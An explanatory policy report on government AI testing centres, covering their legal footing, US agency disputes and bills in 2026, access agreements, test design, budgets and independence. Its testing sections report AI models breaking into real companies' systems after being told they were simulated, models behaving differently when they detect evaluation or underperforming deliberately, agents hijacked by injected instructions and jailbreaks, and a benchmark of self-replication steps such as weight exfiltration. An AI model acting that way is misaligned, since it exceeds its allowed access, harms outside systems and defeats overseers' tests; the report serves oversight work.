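An executive order reaches further, because a president can use one to assign tasks to many agencies at once and set deadlines. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which asks companies to let the government examine certain frontier models before release, gave agencies 30 or 60 days for most of its tasks. But an order cannot appropriate money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this one relies on existing funds.

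An order also lasts only as long as presidents want it. Trump rescinded Biden's after less than fifteen months. The AI Safety Institute lost the instructions the order had given it but survived, probably because the Commerce Department had placed its staff in an agency with statutory duties of its own.

A statute takes the longest to obtain and is the hardest to remove. It can give a centre things that no minister can grant, such as the power to compel companies or an exemption from the normal rules on pay. It does not guarantee funding. For example, the law that founded the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force 31 years after Congress stopped funding the office. For most founders, it is sensible to follow South Korea in opening the centre by ministerial decision and asking for a statute soon afterwards. Waiting for the statute would delay the opening by years, but without one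 each new minister could change the centre's mission.

### The American dispute of 2026

In spring 2026, US officials openly disagreed over whether a civilian or a security agency should host AI evaluation. The NSA was already testing Mythos, according to Defense One (2026), when the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a new evaluation centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. Commerce Department officials resisted the proposal. The Washington Post's sources described the conflict as a knife fight (Uren, 2026). *The White House is at war with itself* (The Next Web) also identifies a third, pro-industry faction.

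CAISI lost influence early on. On 5 May it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but a few days later it deleted the announcement at the White House's request. Gold's sources say the White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies.

Those who want a security agency in charge point to the intelligence agencies' extensive knowledge of cybersecurity and AI. Uren concedes that placing a centre within them "does make a lot of sense". Mythos strengthened the case for a security agency because its skill at hacking frightened officials. Testing that skill properly may also require secret information, such as which flaws foreign governments are currently exploiting.

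Supporters of a civilian lead reply that CAISI has a head start in building the staff and equipment for testing models. Much of the industry sees it as the natural point of contact. Some officials told Gold that CAISI is the only agency with the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate matters. Uren's own objection is that AI companies also worry that models could help people make biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality.

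The security agencies' capacity is also in doubt. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that the NSA has avoided steep cuts, but that a politically motivated purge of its leadership in 2025 could hamper its work on testing.

The argument from secrecy is weaker than it looks. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and national security experts from other agencies take part in its evaluations through a taskforce called TRAINS. A centre in a civilian department can therefore get access to secrets more easily than an intelligence agency can gain a reputation for openness. The argument from breadth is stronger, and it leads to Uren's conclusion that the intelligence agencies should help assess models without running the whole process. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, likewise told Defense One that the Commerce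 Department should have a role.

The administration moved further towards the security side. Executive Order 14409 put the NSA first among the agencies that were to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's summary of tasks mentions NIST only once, among the agencies helping the Treasury with a separate framework under which companies disclose their models. The order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that by August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but would not say which companies were taking part.

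In October the White House also moved to bring in officials from the civilian side. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Part of the problem may have been that the centre already had several managers, since Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run it about six months earlier.

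As a result, the work is roughly divided by secrecy rather than subject. The NSA leads on classified cyber tests, CAISI leads on unclassified evaluations, and the White House increasingly directs both. It is unclear who would lead if a question about biological weapons depended on secret intelligence, and a government copying the arrangement should decide this in advance.

### Bills to put CAISI into law

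Congress has still not authorised CAISI, although members of both parties tried to do so in 2026. The bill that seems to have got furthest is H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June.

As introduced, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would keep the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in NIST but rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The director would gain a place in any interagency process the White House convenes on AI policy, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. If this had been law in the spring, the White House could not lawfully have kept CAISI out of such meetings.

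The bill otherwise gives the centre no authority to regulate or to make or enforce rules. It also bars any federal, state, local or tribal government in the United States from regulating an activity on the basis of what a company tells the centre about it. This is the standards agency approach in its purest form, in which companies can be frank because their disclosures cannot be used to regulate them. It also means that a state regulator could not act on the information even if it revealed a serious danger.

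The bill would also leave open where the centre sits in the long term. It allows the commerce secretary to study whether the centre should move elsewhere in the department or become an agency in its own right. The whole section would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the centre's legal basis would lapse at the end of 2031, nine months before the end of the last budget year for which the bill authorises money. The amount of money is also unsettled. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient", proposed an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it.

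Obernolte has a second proposal, written with the Democrat Lori Trahan. The discussion draft, Office of Representative Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has the same date as Executive Order 14409. It would establish CAISI in statute and, as Cybersecurity Dive explains, have it certify the outside bodies that audit large developers. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, so the centre would not become independent. The draft would also preempt state laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Preemption is the draft's most contentious feature, and tying the centre to it puts a fairly uncontroversial provision at risk.

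In the Senate, Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced a bill in February to authorise CAISI and create test facilities with the national laboratories (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). Another measure, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (BillTrack50, 2026), went to committee on 27 April. Cantwell has also proposed a broader framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

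None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The unanimous committee vote suggests that there is little opposition to the idea of a statute. The disputes are about money and about which other measures are included in the same bill.

### Which bodies survive a change of government

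| Body | Host | Legal basis | Year | Powers | Changes of name or mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | NIST, in the US Commerce Department | Department's decision, after an executive order since rescinded | 2023 | Tests by agreement | US AI Safety Institute until June 2025; CAISSI since autumn 2026; moved from safety towards security and competition with rivals |
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministerial decision | 2023 | Tests by agreement | Taskforce until November 2023; "Safety" became "Security" in February 2025; more work on criminal misuse |
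| NSA AI Security Center | NSA, in the US Department of Defense | Decision of the agency's director | 2023 | Guidance and technical help | Same name; wider tasks since June 2026 |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision, then the AI Act | 2024 | Supervises general-purpose models; the Commission can fine developers | Same name; took on the Act's tasks from August 2024 |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Government-funded laboratory under the science ministry | Ministry's decision, then the AI Basic Act | 2024 | Research and testing | Statutory basis since January 2026 |

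CAISI, UK AISI and the South Korean institute all outlasted a change of governing party, although none had its own statute in force at the time. The Office of Technology Assessment had a statute but closed within a year of a new majority taking office. The EU AI Office has not faced a comparable test, because Ursula von der Leyen stayed on as Commission president in 2024. These are few cases, and a table of existing bodies leaves out those that no longer exist. Still, they suggest that a new government keeps a centre if it can find a use for it, whether or not the centre has its own statute.

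New governments were more willing to change the centres' purpose. In London and Washington they removed the word "safety" from the centres' names, because they associated it with their predecessors' priorities, and shifted the work towards national security. The NSA's centre kept the word "security", which was already in its name. A government that sets up a centre and expects to lose the next election might therefore choose a politically neutral name and include some tasks that the other party also supports.

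A centre can also survive but lose much of its role. In 2026 CAISI kept its web page and its agreements with companies, but it lost staff, the White House barred it from meetings, and it stopped publishing its findings. A statute would be most useful against this kind of loss, provided it guarantees specific functions, such as a seat in the relevant meetings, and not only the office's existence.

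## Getting access to AI models and testing them

A centre can test any publicly available model without asking the developer. To test a model before its release, or with its safeguards switched off, it needs the developer's help, which centres in the United States and Britain get by agreement. Once the two sides have settled the terms, the developer provides access. The testers prepare a secure place to work, choose which risks to examine, give the model tasks and compare its results with a baseline. They then report to the developer, and test the model again if the developer changes it.

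### The agreement

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. They allowed NIST to "receive access to major new models" before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST's news listings include only a handful of the results.

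A standards institute employs few people who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. CAISI gets this expertise from across government through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce the institute set up in November 2024. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the taskforce's members as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

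Developers will insist on terms about confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The centre should insist on a minimum number of testing days, a right to test again after significant changes, and permission to warn named officials of a serious finding without asking the developer first. These terms will be easier to get before the first test than after a bad result.

### Forms of access

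The simplest form of access is the public interface that any customer gets. Testers can see how the product behaves in ordinary use, but when a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, they cannot tell whether it has the knowledge to do so.

For that reason, developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Tests of such a version show roughly what a criminal could get from the model after breaking its safeguards, or what a foreign state could get after stealing its weights. They don't measure how hard the safeguards are to break, so testers also need the version that the company intends to sell.

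Testers can use internal documents to learn what they cannot see from outside, such as whether the training data contained the test questions. Companies may be reluctant to share these documents. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies that join the new federal framework could face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave).

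A centre needs no agreement to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. CAISI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud processors under its own control. The drawback is that such a model is already public by the time a centre tests it, and nobody can recall it.

### Secure facilities and the incidents of 2026

A test facility has to guard against theft, because an unreleased model is valuable and a copy without safeguards is also dangerous. The Congressional Research Service points out that holding sensitive model details in federal systems gives attackers a target. Testing in classified environments reduces that risk but also limits how many people can take part.

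The facility also has to stop the model from reaching outside systems. In the summer of 2026, days after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). Anthropic later added a fourth case. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. British government testers reported a separate case, so government centres have to plan for this problem too.

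A test facility's isolation must not depend on what the model is told or infers. A network with no physical route to the internet stays isolated even if someone writes the wrong instructions. If a test needs a connection, someone who did not configure that connection should check it before each run.

Second, the facility needs to monitor outgoing traffic and be able to stop a run immediately. Otherwise the testers may learn of a break-in only days later, as OpenAI did. CAISI, under its new name, has since published key practices for incident readiness and response in training and evaluation.

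Isolating agents from the internet makes some tests less realistic, because many agents normally work on the web. It can also make the scores more trustworthy, since an agent with a connection may look up the answer. CAISI has a post on its research blog about this general kind of cheating. A simulated internet is a reasonable compromise, though someone has to build it and keep it convincing.

### Choosing risks, tasks and a baseline

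No centre can test for every risk, so the risks a centre tests for depend largely on its mandate. The tests under Executive Order 14409, unlike CAISI's, cover only cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below their threshold and still be the best available source of advice on making a toxin.

NIST has drafted a four-stage method for turning an organisation's aims into customised tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST calls the result a "TEVV-Athlon", where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

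The tasks may be exam questions with known answers, or practical jobs such as breaking into a practice computer system, where success is easy to check. Either kind loses its value if the answers reach the model's training data. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched a platform to address this problem, called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Outside experts supply original datasets that nobody else can see, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the hidden data and scores them all in the same way. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These are not weapons tests, but a centre that tests for weapons could copy the arrangement. Because the datasets are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good.

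A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model solves a third of a set of hacking problems, the result may be alarming or reassuring, depending on how many last year's model or a trained person would have solved. For misuse, the most informative baseline is the performance of a person with a search engine and no model, because the comparison shows how much the model adds. This baseline is also the slowest to obtain, since the centre has to recruit people and watch them work.

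### CAISI's studies of DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, is unusually open about its design. CAISI compared the model with American ones on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five fields. PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself, and a restricted part of ARC-AGI-2 were not public. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on six of the nine benchmarks.

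| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
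| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |

CAISI combined such scores using item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats each model as a pupil with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated the abilities that best fit the observed results and put them on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving the same task.

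CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own report had put it level with American models that were two months old. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out an error in its setup. Its figure is therefore more trustworthy than DeepSeek's, though it still depends on weighting the five fields equally. The hacking score, which matters most for security, is also estimated from only a sample of the tasks.

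An earlier study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When a common jailbreaking technique was used, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

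Commerce Secretary Lutnick greeted that study with the words "American AI dominates". There is some evidence that the centre also publishes results less favourable to American models, despite its mandate to promote American technology. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

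### UK AISI's test of self-replication

UK AISI has also tested for loss of human control, a danger that the American mandate hardly covers. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which measures whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. RepliBench divides this into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of a protected system, installing the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running. UK AISI tested five models on the benchmark's 86 tasks, which are grouped into 20 families.

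The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 task families, meaning it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It passed the hardest version of nine. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. UK AISI concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

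That verdict is out of date because the models tested are, but the test design is still useful. By testing the components separately, a centre can see which obstacles remain and when models overcome each one. A single test of the whole task would show only failure until a model first succeeded.

### Reporting and retesting

Testers normally report weaknesses to the developer first, so that it can fix them before others learn of them. NIST describes "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of CAISI's agreements. The developer is free to disagree or do nothing.

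After a company repairs a model, testers need to try new attacks as well as repeat the old ones, because the company can block the exact jailbreak they reported and leave a close variant open. The US government came close to requiring such repairs when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable. It worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they returned, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

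Testing should continue after release, because companies update their models and customers connect them to new tools. CAISI's agreements cover this stage as well.

### What the tests cannot show

Time is the most obvious limit on testing. A set of automated questions may take days to run, but a study that compares people working with and without a model takes much longer. Early access gives testers more time, but the model they test will still change. If they get access only once the model is final, they have little chance to influence it.

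A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though less well than people could. Conversely, in the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's models acted recklessly in real systems after being told that the systems were simulated. In both cases, the model's behaviour depends on whether it believes its situation is real. Testers can make tasks look more like ordinary use, but they would struggle to prove that a capable model had not recognised the test.

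Benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in competition mathematics and nearly matched it on science questions. A centre that used only these easier tests would have reported a tie, because only the harder ones showed how far behind DeepSeek was.

Finally, a score depends on the tools and computing budget that testers give the model. CAISI limited each attempt at a hacking or PortBench task to a million weighted tokens (the units of text a model processes), and each attempt at a software repair to half that. It acknowledges that its software repair scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in budget, instructions and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model act as an agent. A determined attacker can use more computing power and has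 months to improve the tools, so testers should treat a score as the least that a model can do. They can also raise the budget in steps. If the score is still rising at the last step, they have not found the model's limit.

All four problems make a reassuring test result less informative than a worrying one. A model that breaks into a test system is clearly able to do so, but one that fails may have had too little time, had the wrong tools or deliberately underperformed.

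### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

CAISI's agreements are now one of two American routes to pre-deployment evaluation. The other comes from Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up two things in consultation with NIST and White House officials.

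The first is a classified benchmarking process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting other officials, although the agency has a use for models that are good at hacking.

The second is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give it access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the text, the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model. This may be considerably earlier than public release, which press accounts usually give as the end point.

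The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. This limit applies only to powers under that section, so the Commerce Department remained free to use its export control powers against Anthropic later the same month.

The White House met its deadline for the framework, having taken comments on a draft from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Because the document is unpublished, most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a briefing on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) relays their account:

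- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither of those terms clearly.
- It excludes open models.
- The government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
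- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement. It is still unclear who the trusted partners are, which metrics the tests use and how the government will report the results.

The framework's largest known gap is that it excludes open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. But American developers of open models, unlike Chinese ones, have reason to seek Washington's favour. Testing before release matters most for open models because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering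 extending the framework to open-weight models.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary access can start at once, which is a great advantage. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, presents the argument that a voluntary scheme now is worth more than a mandatory one that arrives years late. A president who wanted compulsory clearance would also need legal authority for it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system that had no basis in statute.

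Critics of compulsory oversight fear it would harm the industry. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, prefers standards that practitioners develop through experience, and warns that licensing can end up protecting established companies from competition. The DeepLearning.AI article adds that mandatory tests would slow American developers but not their foreign rivals. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, is more concerned about state power. It warns that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including ones that restrict speech.

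One argument for compulsion is that developers can stay out of a voluntary system. The Congressional Research Service notes that such a system has gaps if major developers decline to take part. The least careful developer has the most reason to decline. Companies that do take part can still choose what to reveal. After the break-ins of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. Internal use is a weakness of every scheme tied to release dates, because a model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside has access to it.

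In the United States, the line between voluntary and mandatory oversight was also unclear in 2026. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in June to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted customers, but did not want such arrangements to become permanent. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the administration's framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes it as preapproval in practice. If both are correct, companies face much of the pressure of a licensing system without the published criteria and rights of appeal that a statute could provide.

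Most objections to compulsion are objections to a government veto over releases, which goes further than a duty to provide access. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill before Congress, would make pre-deployment evaluation mandatory for certain models. A law on frontier models could require developers to provide access for a fixed number of days, then let them release the model whatever the testers had found. Supporters of a power to stop releases would then have to argue for it separately.

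## Staff, money and independence

A centre may have only a few weeks to use a model, regardless of how it gets access, so the staff, computers and money have to be in place before the model arrives.

### What a testing centre needs

Running a benchmark is only a small part of an evaluation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of CAISI's work in 2026 and described what else testers do. They try different scaffolding to find out what a model can do at its best, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, used brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. A centre needs engineers for this work, as well as specialists in the dangers it tests for, people to run secure computers, and people who can explain results to officials.

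IFP expects test suites to last many years before they need major updates, which would free the staff who wrote them for other work. That looks optimistic given how quickly benchmarks saturate, so founders should treat writing tests as a permanent expense.

| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15m in fiscal 2026; $28m requested for fiscal 2027 | Less than a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) |
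| UK AISI | £360m in total backing (May 2026); £120m more announced in October 2026 | Roughly 100 (May 2026) |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 140, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (2026) |

CAISI's $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists a fiscal 2027 request to raise the centre's base budget from $11 million to $28 million, while funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole would fall by about 14%. In November, an Associated Press story on ABC News still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

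The British figures come from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) and, for the October addition, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. The two ratios agree once the loan is counted, and both imply that UK AISI gets $80 million to $90 million a year. The headcount is less certain, because UK AISI itself claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams.

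The EU AI Office is the largest of the three, but it also has the most to do. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities. The headcount in the table comes from a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported. When enforcement began in August 2026, the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of advanced models had 71 people between them, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would still leave them well short of the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030, a figure cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

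None of these bodies can match the AI companies on pay. Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI's staff earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000). The New York Times reports that many of the British staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. IFP's estimates for CAISI use a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington.

### A budget for fifteen evaluations a year

Public estimates of the staff needed per evaluation are rare. One appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which describes a fellow's plan for testing models under Executive Order 14409. The plan assumes 15 to 30 evaluations a year and 38 to 58 staff. The budget below uses the lower figures and IFP's rates of $350,000 a year per employee, including benefits and running costs, and one manager or support worker for every eight technical staff.

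| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 evaluators, 12 infrastructure engineers, 6 report writers | 38 × $350,000 | $13.3m |
| Managers and support staff | 5 × $350,000 | $1.75m |
| Other overheads | 10% of staff costs | $1.5m |
| Outside experts and grants | 10% of staff costs and overheads | $1.7m |
| Computing power | 8% of staff costs and overheads | $1.3m |
| Total | | about $19.5m |

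Each evaluation costs about $1.3 million. The total for all the evaluations is close to the bottom of the federation's range for running costs, $20 million to $50 million a year. It would use up nearly all of the $20 million a year in Obernolte's bill, leaving almost nothing for writing standards or following foreign models. According to Transformer, $20 million was the most a House budget rule allowed.

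The computing figure in the table looks too low. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of credits, and fifteen jobs of that size would cost $6 million, more than four times the amount in the table. The staffing figures may be too high. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations in its first two and a half years, about 16 a year, with fewer people and many other duties. Many of those evaluations presumably took much less work than the ones the federation has in mind, so a centre's annual count is of little use unless the centre also reports how much work each evaluation took.

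### Independence from industry

A centre's findings should not depend on the companies it tests, the politicians it serves, or its own wish to see its standards proved right. A centre can lack any one of these kinds of independence and still have the other two.

Companies can gain influence through staff who move between industry and government. A tester who hopes to work for a company later has a reason to go easy on it. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Some of the institute's staff call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

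UK AISI has shown little sign of leniency. According to the New York Times, it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But companies have some reason to welcome findings that help them repair their products. A public finding that delayed a profitable launch would be a better test of the institute's independence, but it has no power to delay launches.

Donated access to models creates another form of dependence. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million of model credits to a new British biosecurity initiative. That is more than the £165 million of public money announced for the initiative's laboratory and for countermeasures against pathogens. The credits may well do good, and they probably cost the companies much less than their face value. But researchers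 who build their methods around donated models will find it awkward to criticise the donors, and expensive to continue their work if the credits stop.

A developer that voluntarily gives a centre early access to a model is also doing it a favour, and the centre's reputation can come to depend on that access. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing, and experts widely cited the findings it released six days after the announcement.

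Company-written tests are the third route by which developers can influence oversight. A developer that chooses the benchmarks can choose those on which its model does well, as when DeepSeek rated V4 Pro much closer to the best American models than CAISI did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify developers' safety claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. UK AISI writes its own tests but does not learn how companies train their top models, so it has only part of what such an audit would need.

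### Independence from political leaders

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly, often abruptly. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after a year in the post. Insurance Journal (2025) said her departure left the institute's direction under President Trump unclear. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute. He reportedly left after four days.

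Accounts of Burns's departure differ. The Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it selected someone else while Burns was still being onboarded.

The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after about three months. An official said the appointment had been "always intended to be temporary", according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who had led NIST only since the end of June, also became the centre's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the centre still had none in early November.

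If the Post's account is right, the White House was acting on a quarrel with Anthropic rather than a rule about conflicts of interest. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but the reports mention only Anthropic, which was then in open conflict with the Pentagon. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. Concern about a director's ties to a company he is supposed to test would be reasonable, and a written rule would have applied it to every company. Burns would also have known before he accepted the job whether he qualified.

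Vacancies alone do not prove interference. UK AISI also still had an interim director in May 2026, eight months after his appointment. Transformer reported a more serious development, the administration's decision in June to stop CAISI publishing its model assessments. By August, members of Congress were asking why publication had stopped.

Elected leaders are entitled to decide what a centre works on. Moving UK AISI towards criminal misuse was an ordinary political choice, whether or not it was a good one. But leaders should not control the results, because if a minister can suppress or soften them, nobody can rely on the centre's reassuring findings, even when they are accurate.

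### Independence of judgement

Even a centre free of outside pressure can judge its own standards poorly. If the same officials write a test and decide who has passed it, nobody else can notice if they set the wrong threshold or applied it unevenly.

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both helps write the classified benchmarks and decides which models meet them. Mingyan Liu, a policy fellow, criticises this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026). Liu warns that a mistake could hold up a harmless model at the developer's expense or let a dangerous one reach the market without safeguards. The secrecy also gives companies less reason to volunteer, since they cannot see the test or check that their rivals face the same one.

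Liu proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing. The candidates include MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so AI developers do not fund them. The process would run as follows:

1. The agencies named in the order write the benchmarks, as they do now.
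2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Department of Defense assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. It reports, for each standard, that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is undetermined.
5. The NSA's director reads the report and decides.

The precedent is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Independent assessors examine a service's security, and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

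Liu estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year. Liu accepts that the proposal would also take time, because it puts another organisation between the developer and the decision, but does not estimate how many days. A week of paperwork would take up nearly a quarter of a 30-day window. The department could avoid most of that delay by signing the contracts in advance, with only the model's name left blank.

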